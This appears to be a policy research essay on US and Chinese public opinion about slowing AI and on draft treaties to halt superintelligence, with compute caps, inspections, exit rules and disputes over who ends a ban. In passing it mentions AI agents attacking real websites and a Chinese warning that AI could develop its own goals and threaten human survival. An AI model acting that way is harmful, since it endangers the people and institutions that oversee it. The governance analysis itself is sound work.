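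In an older survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits. Because the same people answered twice, something else in the questionnaire might explain part of the change. A fairer test would warn only a random half of the sample about China.

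Most Americans surveyed in September 2023 also rejected the argument that it is better for America than China to build superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute and the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,118 people, and 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that the survey worded the China argument five ways, and a majority rejected it each time.

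Most people in the CBS survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down. Both would be possible if the American lead were large enough or if China slowed down too. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 64% supported a measure that Beijing would resent, export controls on AI to China and other adversaries. Much of the American public seems to want roughly what Amodei proposed, a slower pace combined with restrictions on China.

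Two of the institute's questions come closer to asking about a mutual limit. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans how to use their country's advantage in AI. According to TIME, 50% wanted to use it to prevent any country from building powerful AI, and 23% wanted to race China. In June 2026, 55% supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them, after reading the objection that China might continue "without restrictions". Shared standards are guardrails rather than a limit, though, and respondents also read an argument in favour that mentioned coordinating with allies, so some may have imagined an agreement without China.

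Republican voters support domestic AI rules more than international agreements. In that 2026 poll, 77% preferred mandatory domestic standards to no regulation, but only 49% supported the international standards. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. These views would make it harder to ratify a treaty, which would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators if every senator voted.

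### What surveys can say about Chinese opinion

At least one Chinese survey, a 2023 poll by Yi Zeng's institute, included a question about a pause. Fewer respondents supported a pause than supported safety rules. The sample was not nationally representative, and the poll predates China's best models. It did not include a question about a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The large international surveys that include China mostly cover AI's benefits, public trust in it and its regulation, not a ban or a pause. A 2024 Ipsos survey found that 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. A public this enthusiastic might resist a broad pause, but someone who likes translation software could still oppose building superintelligence.

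Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Such respondents are probably more likely to use AI at work and to benefit from it. Farmers and older people, who may know little about AI, are harder to reach online. Weighting the answers by age or region would only partly correct this, because villagers who join online panels are not typical of villagers in general.

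Political caution can also distort Chinese survey answers. The political scientists Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Using a list experiment, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones, they estimated that true support was between 50% and 70%. Questions about AI are less sensitive, so the distortion is probably smaller.

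Respondents' caution could also push their answers in either direction. Beijing promotes AI, which may discourage complaints about it, but Xi insists on human control, which makes it safe to support regulation. The leadership has said nothing about a ban, so a cautious respondent would have no official line to repeat and might choose "don't know".

### Experiments on the terms of an agreement

None of the surveys described above directly compares a permanent limit with a temporary one. Researchers could do this by describing the same US-China agreement to two randomly assigned groups and changing only how long it lasts. With 1,000 people in each group, they would usually detect a difference of six or seven percentage points. They could vary the inspections and China's participation in the same way.

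*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI and for banning advanced AI separately, but the two measures differ in more than how long the limits would last. The questions on slowing cover public campaigns and government regulation, while those on banning include global bans on large data centres and on sentient robots. Someone could therefore score lower on banning because they don't mind sentient robots rather than because they dislike lasting limits.

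Experiments on other agreements suggest which terms might matter in an AI agreement. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of climate agreements with randomly chosen terms. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and had independent monitoring. An AI agreement raises the further worry that a country could gain a decisive weapon by cheating, which is not a risk when a country cheats on emissions.

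The nuclear freeze of the 1980s is a better parallel. Campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time. In a New York Times poll of May 1982, about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one if either side could cheat without being caught, or if the Soviet Union would end up somewhat stronger. Pollsters asked the same people about these conditions one after another, which may have exaggerated the effect. Even so, the drop in support was much larger than the 14-point shift in the survey on China and AI. Support for a mutual AI limit might fall just as sharply if voters thought inspectors could not catch cheating.

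In a survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4% of respondents placed a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply, presumably with limits on AI.

### Experts and officials

AI researchers are more divided about speed than the public is. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Their views may have changed since, given that AI agents have attacked real websites. AI Impacts also didn't specify in the question who would slow down or whether China would join in.

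Researchers may be readier than the public to accept international oversight. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They gave the UN an average of 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 1.06 in a similar survey. This matters for a conditional prohibition because someone has to decide when AI is safe enough. Bryson Gillette's respondents put international scientific organisations first among those who should decide about superhuman AI, so Americans may trust foreign scientists more than they trust the UN.

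Scientists do not negotiate for either country, and surveys of the officials who do would be hard to interpret. An American official has little reason to tell a pollster what the United States would concede to China, and a Chinese official could risk his career by guessing what Xi would accept. Former officials can speak more freely, but their views may be out of date.

### Playing Washington and Beijing

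Policy exercises require people to make decisions under pressure instead of stating opinions. The best known on AI is Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers linked to Cambridge University. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and choose which technologies to develop and which policies to adopt. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years.

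Players often reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to keep them robust. Weak cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could catch up quickly by stealing its rival's work. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that racing was destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These results are weak evidence about the real governments. The game's designers decided how dangerous advanced AI was, how quickly it improved and how easily one team could steal from another. If the rules make uncontrolled AI likely to cause a disaster, cooperation will look wise, whatever the players believe about the real world. Some of the facilitators who reported the patterns had also designed the game, and the game was not a controlled experiment.

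A game that lasts one afternoon may also make agreements look too fragile. Unlike a state that expects years of benefit from an agreement, a player has little to lose by cheating in the last round. But players may also agree more easily than real leaders would, since nobody will lose an election or a job over the result. Such a game is a particularly poor test of a permanent ban, because no player has to live under one.

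RAND, an American research institute that often works for the Pentagon, has run exercises in which players act as the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. In one scenario, they had to respond to a deadly cyberattack without knowing at first whether a foreign state or an uncontrolled AI had launched it. These exercises can test how Washington might make decisions, but not whether Beijing would accept a limit, because the players were all on the American side. Other exercises include a Chinese team, but its players are often Americans or Europeans, who may act on their own assumptions about how China behaves.

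Policy exercises could still help show how the length of a limit affects whether players accept it and keep to it. Organisers could run the same scenario many times, offer half the groups a two-year pause and the other half a permanent ban, and record which offers the players accepted and which they later broke. Chinese experts would need to play the Chinese side, and organisers would have to hide from players when the game would end.

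### Whether opinion changes policy

Americans can support a limit without caring enough to vote for it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician known for his fights with the AI industry, commissioned the poll, so it had no reason to play down the issue.

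Scholars disagree about how much voters influence policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the views of the affluent and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans want the same thing on most questions, so average citizens often get their way. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that public opinion had shaped American policy on trade, immigration and international conflicts, and predicted that its influence on AI policy would grow.

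The nuclear freeze was popular with Americans but never became policy. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for it in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea and Reagan opposed it throughout. AI companies have at least as much reason to fight a limit as arms manufacturers had, though some of their leaders now support slowing down.

The American public is clearly unhappy with Trump's AI policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in late September thought AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans, and that only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the same poll, about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than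 half thought it highly important to compete with China. This discontent may partly explain why Trump accepted guardrails after the midterms, but he cannot run again, and he still opposes slowing down.

Politicians have responded faster to local opposition to data centres. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that candidates from both parties were embracing a pause on data centres because voters had turned against having them nearby. Mike Rogers, Michigan's Republican Senate nominee, supported a one-year moratorium. If enough states adopted such a moratorium, they could unintentionally slow American AI without any promise from China.

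China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they watch public opinion and sometimes give way to it. In late 2022 they abandoned strict COVID controls within weeks of widespread protests, although the economy and the spread of the virus also pushed them to do so. There is no comparable public pressure for a limit on AI. The leaders are more likely to hear the case for a limit from scientists, who already have access to them. In April 2025, for example, a professor from Xi'an lectured the Politburo on AI. A survey of the scientists who advise Beijing could be more informative than a poll of the Chinese public, if the scientists felt free to answer honestly.

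## Draft agreements tested against both suspicions

Neither government has published the text of a limit on AI capability, so the existing drafts come from researchers and campaigners. They had to settle questions that can be left vague in a speech, such as when the limit ends, who decides that, how a country may leave, and what happens to the country that is ahead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, proposed a global moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) wrote a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with 15 articles and a commentary. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

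### What the MIRI draft would stop

Under one draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that promise not to build superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the main rules limit how many computing operations a training run may use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
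| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Any training below 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill starts ten times higher, at 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't improve them much.

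A cap on computing power also weakens over time, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years from now a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today (3⁵ = 243). They therefore want to restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

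The same estimate implies that a short limit can be narrower than a long one. In six months, better methods would make a given amount of computing power go only about 1.7 times as far, so a six-month pause might work without any control on research, but a halt lasting decades could not. Governments comparing the two would have to consider the long limit's additional restrictions as well as its duration.

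### How each side would check the other

Each country would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so smaller clusters could break the ban only very slowly. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

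Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic inside the declared facilities, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Monitoring devices built into chips could eventually replace some inspectors and reveal less about a laboratory's methods, but the authors expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

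To enforce the research limits, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would be a remarkable promise for Beijing.

Hidden chips would be the hardest problem. According to the paper, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but might miss one with 1,000. On the paper's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s could finish a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and a run the size of GPT-4's in about eight months. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, and a Chinese register would be most likely to miss these chips. Washington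 would therefore probably distrust the register from the start.

Either country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country. But an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus. Read literally, this rule lets each country block inspections of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Negotiators would almost certainly have to remove the veto for the inspections to reassure anyone.

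The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the agreement. If it couldn't agree, the draft would still allow members to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort, and the target would promise not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine either nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on its data centres.

### No end date and a costly exit

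The agreement would be "of unlimited duration", with a review every three years. But it is meant only to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. Under the proposal, the restrictions could be lifted once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. The proposal also mentions controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the technology.

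None of these conditions appears in the article on duration. The council could end the limit only by amending the agreement, which would require both members' consent. The prohibition is meant to be conditional, but it has the legal form of a permanent ban, which either the United States or China could keep in force by refusing to amend the agreement.

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it might not be enough. They also argue that leaders could shorten a long halt if they later decided they needed less time. This is sensible if everyone wants the same thing, but a government that expects its rival to block an early end has reason to insist on a fixed end date.

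A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a formula common in arms treaties. Unusually, it would have to spend those 12 months destroying its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or transferring them to places the council approved. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

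In principle, this would largely address Beijing's worry that the next American president could simply give notice and resume the race with the world's largest stock of chips. But a president determined to leave might refuse to give up the hardware, and other countries would have to decide whether to use sanctions or force. The paper mentions, but does not include, a stronger measure: switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. Washington would probably see a Chinese off switch in American data centres as a weapon that Beijing could use in a dispute over Taiwan.

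### What would happen to the American lead

The paper acknowledges that its draft agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share that lead with China, so he can be expected to object to the draft. But the draft's articles would affect models and chips differently, and some articles favour the United States.

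The agreement would stop American companies from extending their lead in models, but they could keep running the models they already had. A ceiling well above today's best models would let Chinese laboratories catch up before they reached it. The MIRI ceiling is below today's best models, so it would leave the two countries roughly where they were when they signed. Beijing's lock-in objection therefore applies fully to it.

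The draft would make it much easier for China to buy American chips. Sales between members would have "a presumption of approval", which would undo most US export controls. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so the United States could still block them. The restrictions on chip research might also stop Huawei from ever catching up with Nvidia, depending on whether officials counted catching up as an advance.

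The draft answers the stalling objection better. Because it has no end date, neither side could prepare a new design and wait for the halt to expire. The council could also limit yearly chip production to prevent large stockpiles from building up during the halt. American officials would then have less reason to fear that China was using the time to catch up, if inspectors could see enough.

In 2025 the authors judged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree. There has been some movement since. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative outlet, but the *Qiushi* article did not call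 for slowing down.

The same post gives its author's impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AI to match humans but not to far exceed them. Such companies might not mind an explicit ban on superintelligence, since they don't expect to build it, but they would strongly object to a cap of 10²⁴ operations because it would stop their present work. Z.ai, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

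### A condition, a term of years or a scale of risk

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement has a much simpler rule, which requires public support and scientists' agreement on safety. In a version of their paper for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to put the statement into practice.

The statement says that governments should lift the prohibition only once both conditions hold, but it doesn't oblige them to lift it then. The second condition, public support, is also awkward for a treaty between these two countries. Polls and elections would show whether Americans supported superintelligence, but China's leaders could probably produce or withhold public support to suit their bargaining position.

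*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets a number of years instead. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while governments create international institutions and scientists work out how to control such systems. The 20 years are a target for how long the measures should last, but negotiators could easily make them a fixed term.

With a fixed term, nobody has to certify that AI is safe before the limit ends, so neither government can block its end. But the limit would expire even if scientists had learned nothing, and both sides, knowing the date, could spend the last years hiring researchers and stockpiling chips. A twenty-year term is far longer than any estimate of China's lag in models or chips, so Beijing could complain that the limit would keep China behind for a generation. Washington might worry more about how many chip factories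 China could build in that time.

Liu Chong offered a Chinese alternative just after the September summit. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for governments to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. He would rather they agree on shared terms for describing risk and adjust their response as the danger grows. On 30 September, the South Korean news agency Newspim summarised a South China Morning Post report on his proposal.

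His examples go further than most Chinese statements. He said governments, companies and researchers would need common criteria for when an AI's independent behaviour becomes dangerous, which actions count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. He named no threshold, and although he is a scholar at a security ministry's think tank, he did not speak for the government. He also said the two countries need not share core technology or model parameters, and that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their models are closed.

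Chinese and American experts have begun work on a shared vocabulary. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says that it and Brookings have held 14 meetings of their dialogue since October 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terms. After seven years, the two governments still have not agreed on a definition of an AI incident, so work on definitions alone may be too slow to limit AI much.

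Liu's colleague Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, seems more comfortable with red lines. In a commentary for HK01, Li suggested that a multilateral framework could "cap" the intensity of competition or set red lines for it. Either would limit competition rather than AI itself, and Li's examples of unhealthy competition are mostly American trade restrictions. Li also wrote that the two countries are level in AI. Officials who believed that would have less reason to fear a freeze.

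Liu and Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree that nobody can say where the danger begins, but Liu wants a response that changes with the evidence, while Scher and colleagues want a low limit now. A graded response would suit both governments better, since neither would have to give up anything until the danger was plain. Its weakness is that developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the evidence might come too late. Amodei's plan, with its checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, has the same weakness.

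The table compares the four proposals. The rows marked "inferred" are deductions from the proposals' terms and from each government's statements about other proposals.

| | Scher and colleagues | 2025 statement | *A Narrow Path* | Liu Chong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with reviews every three years | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 20 years | None; the response follows the risk |
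| Who decides that it ends | The United States and China, by consensus | Not specified | Nobody, if the term simply runs out | Not specified |
| Effect on the present ranking (inferred) | Roughly freezes models; gives China more chips but perhaps not better chipmaking | Little until a country nears superintelligence | Could freeze it for 20 years if the ceiling is low | Little unless the risk triggers a halt |
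| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews and intelligence agencies | Not specified | National licensing, then international monitoring | Shared criteria and company disclosure |
| Washington's likely complaint (inferred) | It gives up the lead and the chip controls | Chinese scientists can't speak freely | China gains 20 years to build up its chip industry | It is too vague to enforce and asks American companies to disclose first |
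| Beijing's likely complaint (inferred) | It keeps China's chip industry behind | Western scientists would dominate the decision | It locks in the ranking for a generation | A trigger might stop Chinese training while chip controls continue |

### Whose scientists decide?

Suppose six years into a prohibition, an American laboratory announces a way to control superintelligence. American scientists examine it and think it works. The laboratory shows Chinese scientists only a summary, because the full method would help a rival build superintelligence, and they are not convinced.

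If both countries must agree to lift the prohibition, it continues whenever they disagree. American officials may then suspect that Beijing has told its scientists to object until Chinese laboratories are ready to compete. If the Americans can go ahead alone, Beijing may suspect that they declared the method safe because their laboratories were ready first. Both suspicions would be hard to disprove, because Chinese scientists would take a risk by publicly contradicting their leadership and many American experts work for companies that would profit from resuming.

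The word "consensus" is also vague. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. About 62% therefore put it below 10%. That would fall far short of a consensus defined as nine in ten researchers, but it would meet one defined as a simple majority, even though the researchers thought the danger considerable.

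The rule for settling disagreements could matter more than the choice of scientists. As an invented example, the two governments might review the evidence every three years, each with an even chance of being satisfied at any review, independently of the other. If both must be satisfied to end the prohibition, the chance of ending it is one in four at each review, and it lasts 12 years on average. If one is enough, the chance is three in four and the average is four years.

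The country that could resume AI development faster has more to fear from its rival's veto on resuming, while the slower country has more to fear from its rival leaving the agreement early. The United States would probably be faster because it has far more chips. The MIRI draft strongly deters early exit but gives both countries a veto, so on this point it protects China better than the United States. That could change if China were about to overtake the United States when the halt began, because China would then be waiting for American permission to resume.

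Negotiators could agree on the safety tests before anyone knew who would pass them, and let each country choose half of a panel whose members neither country could dismiss. When the panel approved, the cap might rise by one step, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, instead of disappearing. Less would then depend on each decision, since wrongly withholding approval would delay one step rather than the whole technology. Even one step could be too large, though, if a model's abilities jumped unexpectedly.

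### Countries without a vote

A ban run by the United States and China could bind other countries for as long as those two wished. Under the MIRI draft, other members could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and amend the agreement without those members' consent. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members and could face sanctions or military strikes if they tried to build superintelligence. India or France might reasonably ask why Washington and Beijing should decide when its scientists may resume work.

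The objection becomes stronger if the ban ends. The two powers that chose the date could control the first superintelligence and then stop anyone else from building one. Other countries would have shared the burden of waiting without any guarantee of sharing the benefits.

Scher and colleagues reply that the council can admit more members, though they want to keep it small so it can act quickly. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues also suggest pooling resources so members could benefit from AI without a full programme of their own. These are real benefits for a country that could never afford a frontier laboratory, but they are less attractive to one that hopes to have its own. The draft doesn't specify how members would share superintelligence if the world eventually built it.

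The other reply is that every country would want the ban if it understood the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. They think those odds are badly wrong, and that a coalition of major powers could deter a leader who believed the odds. Under this approach, not every government has to agree, but the coalition has to use force if deterrence fails. They also say that 80 years without superintelligence "might well be enough", which could mean two or three generations living under rules that most countries had no vote on.

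Taiwan would need its own arrangement because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The MIRI paper suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing might accept a form that avoided treating Taiwan as a state. But someone would have to inspect TSMC's factories, and Taipei and Washington would probably refuse to let Chinese officials do it.

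A council of only China and the United States would also embarrass Beijing. In September, ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quoted foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling for "true multilateralism". The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that *China Daily* had that month mocked the American companies' slowdown plans as a club that had written its rules before announcing its guest list. Developing countries could say the same of the council. China might prefer to place the agreement under the United Nations, but the Trump administration rejects control by international bodies, and a UN body might take away the veto that makes the MIRI draft safer for China.
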